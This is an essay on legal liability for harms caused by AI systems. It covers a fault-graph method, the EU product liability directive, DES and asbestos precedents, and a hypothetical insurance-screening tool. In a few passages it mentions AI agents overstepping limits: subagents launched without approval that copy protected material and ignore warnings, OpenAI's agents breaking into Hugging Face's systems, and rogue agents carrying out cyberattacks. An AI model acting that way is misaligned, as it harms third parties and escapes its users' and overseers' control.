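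Harms are harder to trace when AI agents delegate work to other agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe commercial tools in which one instruction can launch a team of subordinate agents that act without the user's approval. They cite a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who warned that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another. A useful credential would have to pass from each agent to the next and record who authorised each step. It should name the developer and deployer as well as the user, so that searches don't always end with the user.

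### The Operational Agency method

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to use such records to judge fault. An investigator draws a point for each person, company and AI system, then joins them with arrows for commands, design choices and other influences. The AI system can't be liable, but its design provides evidence about the people behind it. The goals they built it to pursue bear on their intent, what it could predict bears on what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards bear on how careful they were. The investigator uses this evidence to rate each arrow heavy, moderate or light.

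In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. If the developer ranked speed above legal compliance, and the logs show that the system ignored warnings of probable infringement, the developer's arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user had also told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

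In the insurers' case, the method could keep a reviewer from taking all the blame. If the vendor supplied a sound tool with clear warnings, the vendor's arrow would be light. The insurer would have a heavy arrow to the tool for doubling the number of flags and another to the reviewer for the ninety-second limit. These ratings concern fault. Mukherjee and Chang state that factual causation has to be proved separately, so the graph can't show which refusals the tool caused.

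Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the method with five real disputes, but they chose the cases and assigned the ratings themselves, so the exercise doesn't test it. One case is the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had thrown her into its path. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over. Mukherjee and Chang treat Cruise's later investigation and recall as evidence that the company should have known of the fault, but what it learned after the crash is weak evidence of what it could have foreseen.

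They also suggest that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks described in its model's training data. If the model was trained on much of the internet, almost any harm could count as foreseeable.

Testing the method properly would mean giving the same case files to several groups of assessors and checking whether they rate the graph's arrows alike. Half the groups could work without the graph, to see whether using it reduces unjustified blame on the nearest actor. Without such a test, the method is best used as a checklist of evidence to request.

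### Who keeps the records, and about whom

Companies could link every output to a user's account and look up the account after a complaint. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that this raises privacy concerns, depends on companies in different countries cooperating, and fails when people run open models on their own computers. Linking outputs to accounts would also create a permanent file on millions of people who have done nothing wrong. California's original Act was narrower, defining "system provenance data" as information that could not reasonably be associated with a particular user (AGORA, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2024). Such data is enough to trace a faulty product, but not to identify a person who misused a sound one. Companies could store identities separately and release them only under a court order.

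Storing claims records costs insurers little. A million files of 5 megabytes each come to 5 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Protecting the medical and financial details in them from thieves for years is more expensive. An insurer could limit the risk by keeping full records of every refusal and a random sample of approvals, and only short entries for other approvals.

The likely defendants, the insurer and the vendor, would hold nearly all of this evidence. Fujitsu held the Horizon error log, and subpostmasters went to prison without seeing it. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to record little and delete early. Depositing hashes of the records with a regulator would expose later changes, but claimants would still need a court to order disclosure of the records themselves.

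Even accurate logs can lead people to blame the wrong person, because software records a user's clicks automatically but a manager's reasons only if someone types them in. In Tempe, a camera filmed the safety driver looking down, but it could not record Uber's decision to remove the second crew member. A claims log might likewise show a reviewer signing after forty seconds without opening an attachment, but omit her target for agreeing with the tool. Design documents and internal specifications, which Mukherjee and Chang expect a claimant's lawyer to request along with the logs, could fill part of this gap. An insurer could fill more of it by storing, with every refusal, the time limit, the agreement target and the name of the manager who set them.

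## Liability rules that reach distant or unidentified causes

A record of the reviewer's time limit may spare her some blame, but it does not get a refused claimant any money from the vendor, because the claimant still can't prove that the tool changed the decision. Courts and legislators have made several rules for people who cannot meet the ordinary requirements of a lawsuit, each removing a different obstacle.

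| Obstacle | Rule | What the claimant still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The person nearest the harm has no money | Vicarious liability: the employer pays | An employee did wrong at work |
| Nobody can prove that the producer was careless | Strict liability | The product was defective and caused the harm |
| The defendant holds the evidence | Disclosure duties and presumptions | Enough facts to make the claim plausible or likely |
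| The maker is unknown | Market-share liability | That type of product caused the harm |
| The cause is uncertain | Proportional liability | How likely it is that the defendant caused the harm |
| Proof in each case is impossible, or the defendant is bankrupt | Compensation fund | She meets the fund's conditions |

### From the worker to the company

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The injured person can collect from a company instead of an employee with no savings. But the blame may stay with the employee, because the claimant still has to show that the employee did wrong. If an insurer gives a reviewer ninety seconds per file, the reviewer might sit through a trial about her own carelessness while the insurer pays. A claim that the insurer was itself negligent in setting the time limit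 would rightly place both the payment and the blame on the insurer.

Vicarious liability applies to software only by analogy, because software is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the law of agency deals well with companies that deploy AI but may not reach the company that trained the system. One American case has gone beyond the deploying companies to their software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant sued a company whose software screened applications for many employers, and a federal judge in California accepted that the vendor could be the employers' agent. The judge decided only that the suit could continue, although Hilbert cites the case as one in which a court held the company liable.

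Strict liability reaches the producer directly, and it may also make producers more willing to discuss danger openly. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect company lawyers to discourage frank warnings about AI, because a warning can later be used as evidence that the company foresaw the harm. Under strict liability, a company's knowledge matters less in deciding whether it must compensate the victim, although it still affects punitive damages in the United States.

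### The EU's new product liability rules

Europe has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developers as manufacturers. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Older products stay under the old rules, but a product counts as new if an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially changes it.

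An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in four ways.

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
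3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can try to rebut all of these presumptions. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that a product without legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule. It also says that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

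Several provisions would prevent a manufacturer from escaping liability by blaming whoever was closest to the harm. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. In a crash like the one in Tempe, a defective driving system would make its manufacturer liable for the whole loss, even if the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. But the victim's own fault can reduce the compensation, so a victim who wrongly accepts some of the blame can also lose money.

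The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software that the manufacturer can still update, the test covers the whole period of its control, so a developer can't rely on what was known at launch. Individual countries may exclude this defence for certain products.

The directive compensates people, not companies, for three types of damage:

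- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, other than the product itself and things used only for work
- loss or corruption of data not used for work.

It also drops a €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so people can claim for smaller losses.

Most diffuse harms fall outside these categories. A purely financial loss, such as a refused insurance payout, does not count by itself, and neither does discrimination or an invasion of privacy. The 23-year-old nobody hired has no claim, nor does a voter nudged by a chatbot or a teenager who withdrew from friends without becoming ill. Parents whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide could have a claim, though.

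Even for physical injuries, the directive has no rule for awarding partial compensation when the cause remains uncertain. Suppose a defective scan-reading tool raises the share of tumours that hospitals miss from 4 to 5 percent. A patient with a missed tumour might prove the defect, and the court might presume that it caused the miss. The manufacturer could reply that four out of five such misses would have happened anyway. The patient would then receive full compensation or none, depending on whether the court accepted that reply, even though the chance that the defect caused the miss was one in five.

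Presumptions can also lead courts to blame a product for harm it did not cause. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Frenchman who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination. Research had not established a link between the two. The court held that the 1985 rules allowed national judges to infer a link from strong circumstantial evidence, but not to presume one automatically whenever certain facts were present. The new rules are somewhat safer than a presumption based on timing, because the claimant normally has to establish a defect before the court presumes causation. The fourth rule is riskier because it allows the court to presume both the defect and causation.

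The directive also has time limits that matter for slow harms. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for an injury that takes a long time to appear. She generally can't rely on the directive against a company until her country turns it into national law. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, found in June that many countries were not making progress. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill, according to Januschewsky.

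### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over a wider range of harms if someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a recruitment system that discriminates against job applicants, a harm the product liability rules don't cover.

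The proposal would have done little for the refused insurance claimants, who would still have had to prove that the tool's output caused their loss. The 2022 text also left out cases where a person made the harmful decision after considering an AI system's advice, on the grounds that the cause is no harder to trace than in cases without AI. A reviewer signs every refusal, so the vendors could have argued that none of the refusals was covered, even those signed by rushed reviewers.

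In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. One parliamentary committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. The Commission officially withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

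The European Parliament debated the issue again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which she said nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

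Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for the failure to reach an agreement. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover parts of the problem. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating anyone.

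Benifei is right about the fines, and victims of discrimination do lose something from the withdrawal. The phone charger comparison is a weaker argument for a new law, because the product liability directive already applies the charger's rules to software. Van Sparrentak has a better argument for her demand that a new law also cover testing and development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The product liability directive doesn't compensate companies, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

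### DES and market-share liability

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the patients' daughters developed cancer as young women. Judith Sindell could not find out who had made the pills her mother took, because about 200 companies had sold DES made to the same formula.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman who could not identify the maker of the pills she blamed for her illness to sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. If the damages were $1 million, a company with 20 percent of the market would pay $200,000. Most of the companies that pay in any one case did not cause that woman's illness, but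 over many cases each pays for roughly the harm its own pills caused.

In 1988 the California court limited market-share liability by deciding that claimants could not collect the shares of companies missing from the lawsuit from the remaining ones. A woman who sued companies with 70 percent of the market would therefore recover 70 percent of her loss. The highest courts of Illinois, Iowa and Missouri rejected market-share liability for DES. Most American courts also refused to extend it to products such as asbestos and lead paint, partly because some versions were more dangerous than others. By contrast, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1992 that a DES victim could claim her whole loss from any one of the companies.

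Market-share liability fits most harms from AI poorly. An insurer that buys a screening tool knows who made it. The maker of the image generator behind a deepfake is often unknown, but generators have very different safeguards. Dividing the damages by market share would charge a careful developer as much as an equally large careless one. The EU directive has a more useful rule for cases where the victim can't identify a product's maker, which makes a distributor liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

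The *Sindell* court also assumed that DES had caused the illness and that only the manufacturer's identity was in doubt. The refused claimants know who the vendors are, but not whether a tool made any difference to them.

### Asbestos and proportional liability

English judges have dealt with a problem closer to the claimants'. Arthur Fairchild developed mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after someone breathes in asbestos fibres. More than one employer had carelessly exposed him to asbestos, and medical science could not show whose fibres had caused the cancer. If two employers expose a worker equally, neither is more likely than not to be the cause, so neither would be liable under the but-for test.

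In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made an exception under which Fairchild's widow had to show only that an employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. If a man worked with asbestos for six years at one firm, three at another and one while self-employed, with equally heavy exposure throughout, the firms would owe 60 and 30 percent of his damages, and he would bear the remaining 10 percent.

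The ruling in *Barker* would have left many families without full compensation, because many of the old employers and their insurers no longer existed. Less than three months later, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made every responsible employer liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), Enid Costello had worked in a factory office, where light exposure to asbestos raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18 percent above the background level. The Supreme Court upheld full compensation, although the excess fraction was 15 percent. Under the ordinary rule, the insurance claimants would get nothing from the vendors, even though their excess fraction is higher, at 20 percent.

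Judges have been reluctant to go much further. *Barker* requires the possible causes to work in the same way, as asbestos from two employers does. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), too much oxygen was one of five possible causes of a premature baby's blindness, and the Lords did not accept that adding to the risk made the hospital liable. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), they refused damages to a man whose doctor's late referral had cut his chance of surviving cancer from 42 to 25 percent. The Court of Appeal did apply the proportional rule to lung cancer in 2016, ordering six employers responsible for 35.2 percent of a man's asbestos exposure to pay that share of his damages.

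A tool's false flag and a reviewer's tiredness cause wrongful refusals in different ways, so the insurance example looks more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*. Matthew Lavy cited mesothelioma claims as evidence that courts can handle difficult causation in AI cases. But to help the refused claimants, English courts would have to go well beyond what they have done in asbestos cases.

### What the three vendors would owe

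Suppose each of the 50,000 wrongful refusals costs a claimant $1,000 that she never recovers from her insurer. Suppose also that defects in the tools caused all 10,000 extra refusals, and that a court is willing to hold the vendors liable for financial loss.

| Rule | Each claimant receives | The vendors pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | $0 | $0 |
| Full liability | $1,000 | $50 million |
| Proportional liability | $200 | $10 million |

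Under ordinary proof, the vendors pay nothing for the $10 million of harm that the tools caused. Under full liability, they pay for that harm and for another $40 million that the tools did not cause. Proportional liability charges them the correct $10 million but divides it equally among all 50,000 claimants. The 10,000 people who each lost $1,000 because of the tools receive only $200, and the other 40,000 receive $200 for losses that the tools did not cause.

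If the vendors' tools screen 50, 30 and 20 percent of the claims, dividing the $10 million by market share gives bills of $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. This is fair only if the tools cause extra refusals at the same rate. If the largest vendor's tool caused 2,000 of the extra refusals, the middle one 3,000 and the smallest 5,000, the vendors should pay $2 million, $3 million and $5 million. Since insurers can record which tool screened each claim, courts should use those records instead of market share.

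The choice of liability rule affects whether useful tools stay in use. Suppose the tools save insurers $30 million a year and do $10 million of harm. If the vendors had to pay $50 million, they would have to charge more than the tools are worth, and insurers would stop using them, a result known as over-deterrence. If the tools saved only $5 million, the vendors could go on selling them under ordinary proof rules even though they did twice as much harm as good. Proportional liability gives the vendors a reason to keep selling the tools in the first case and withdraw them in the second.

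Proportional liability requires deciding how much credit to give a vendor for harm its tool prevents. A tool that causes 10,000 wrongful refusals a year and prevents 15,000 makes claimants as a group better off. If its vendor had to pay $10 million for the refusals it caused and got no credit for those it prevented, it might withdraw the tool, and there would be 5,000 more wrongful refusals a year. If the vendor got full credit, it would owe nothing to the 10,000 people it harmed. Full credit gives vendors better incentives, but those 10,000 people would need compensation from another source.

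A more serious objection is that the science may be weak. The $10 million bill assumes that the tools caused the whole increase. If a cut in reviewers' time caused half of it, the vendors should pay $5 million, and if it caused all of it, they should pay nothing. Makers of breast implants agreed to pay billions before anyone had published a large study with a comparison group. Under proportional liability, a lawyer might win money with a weak study that suggested even a small risk. Courts should therefore require at least a good comparison group and a reasonable effort to rule out other causes before letting claimants use an excess fraction this way.

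### American proposals

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a law that includes a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits. If a lender ignored a vendor's clear warnings, for example, a jury could assign 80 percent of the fault to the lender and 20 percent to the vendor. This makes it harder for either company to avoid liability by blaming the other. But the plaintiff must first prove discrimination, and the rule does not cover a tool that makes mistakes about everyone equally often.

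Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which lets a victim collect from one if the other can't pay. They mostly leave developers and deployers to divide liability by contract, because both are usually companies that can negotiate in advance. That is reasonable when the deployer is a large insurer, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers.

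Their proposal works best for a single loss to which several parties contributed. It would work less well for the three vendors, which mostly harmed different people. If the smallest vendor went bankrupt and each vendor owed only its own share, the claimants would receive $8 million ($160 each) instead of $10 million. Joint and several liability would cover the missing $2 million, but only by charging the other two vendors for harm done by a competitor's tool. Compulsory insurance would avoid both problems.

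A bipartisan group of U.S. senators wants makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators are mainly concerned about cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability would help little with diffuse harms, because it requires even stronger proof than a civil suit.

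Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. That protection makes sense when a lawyer fails to check a citation. It would be unfair to a doctor who had no practical way to spot a tool's mistake, and it might make that doctor a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

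Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* against laws written for particular technologies, because they soon become outdated and tend to protect large existing companies. He thinks ordinary tort and contract law can adapt. *Sindell* and *Fairchild* give him some support, since judges made both exceptions without new legislation. But the judges kept those exceptions narrow, and Parliament had to pass an Act to protect families from the consequences of *Barker*. His objection applies less to the EU's product liability directive, because it covers ordinary products such as toasters as well as chatbots.

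### Paying from a common fund

A compensation fund can pay people without a lawsuit, even if the responsible company is bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to use such schemes when nobody is liable or the liable parties cannot pay.

Hilbert suggests three American models for AI. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people for certain injuries, which are presumed to have been caused by the vaccine. Nuclear operators must contribute to pooled insurance. Under the Superfund law, companies that contributed to pollution pay to clean it up. American courts have usually held each polluter liable for the whole cost unless it can show that its part of the damage is separable, although Hilbert describes each one as liable for its own share.

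The vaccine fund depends on research to decide which injuries to presume a vaccine caused and how soon after vaccination they must appear. Nobody could yet write a similar list for chatbots and loneliness, so an AI fund would still need good evidence. Payments can also mislead the public. Hilbert notes that about 60 percent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. Anyone who treated every award as proof of causation would blame vaccines for too many injuries, and people could make the same mistake with an AI fund.

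Some funds already compensate people when the cause of their harm is uncertain. A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer pays in full if there is at least a 50 percent chance that radiation at work was the cause. Below that, payments fall in steps to a quarter of the full amount for a 20 percent chance. On the same scale, each refused claimant would get $250.

A levy of $10 on each of the million claims that the tools screen would raise the $10 million needed for proportional payments, but a flat levy would give vendors no reason to improve their tools. If the smallest vendor caused 5,000 of the extra refusals, as in the earlier example, it would pay the same $10 a claim as the largest vendor, even though its tool did $25 of harm per claim and the largest vendor's did $4. Setting each vendor's levy according to an independent audit of its tool would correct this.

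### Claims that nobody brings

Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $200. If one in ten of the 50,000 refused claimants realises that her claim was valid, and one in twenty of those suspects that software was to blame, 250 might sue. Proportional liability would then cost the vendors $50,000 instead of $10 million.

Group actions can help, and the EU directive lets someone claim on behalf of several injured people. But courts may still want evidence about each person. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim for about four million iPhone users over secret tracking because the claimant sought the same sum for everyone without proof of what happened to each.

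Regulation often handles small losses better than lawsuits do. Hilbert points out that lawsuits take years, and recommends a specialist agency that could require approval before companies release the riskiest AI systems. A regulator might also be able to order the insurers to recheck every refusal. If they had refused 150,000 claims in a year, 50,000 of them wrongly, and each recheck took a reviewer twenty minutes at $60 an hour, the rechecks would cost $3 million. Claimants would receive up to $50 million that their insurers owed them, and nobody would have to work out which refusals the tools had caused.

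Under that order, the vendors would pay nothing for their defective tools unless the insurers could recover the cost of the extra mistakes from them. The order also depends on a regulator that knows about the problem and is willing to act. In the Robodebt case, the government itself ran the faulty system.
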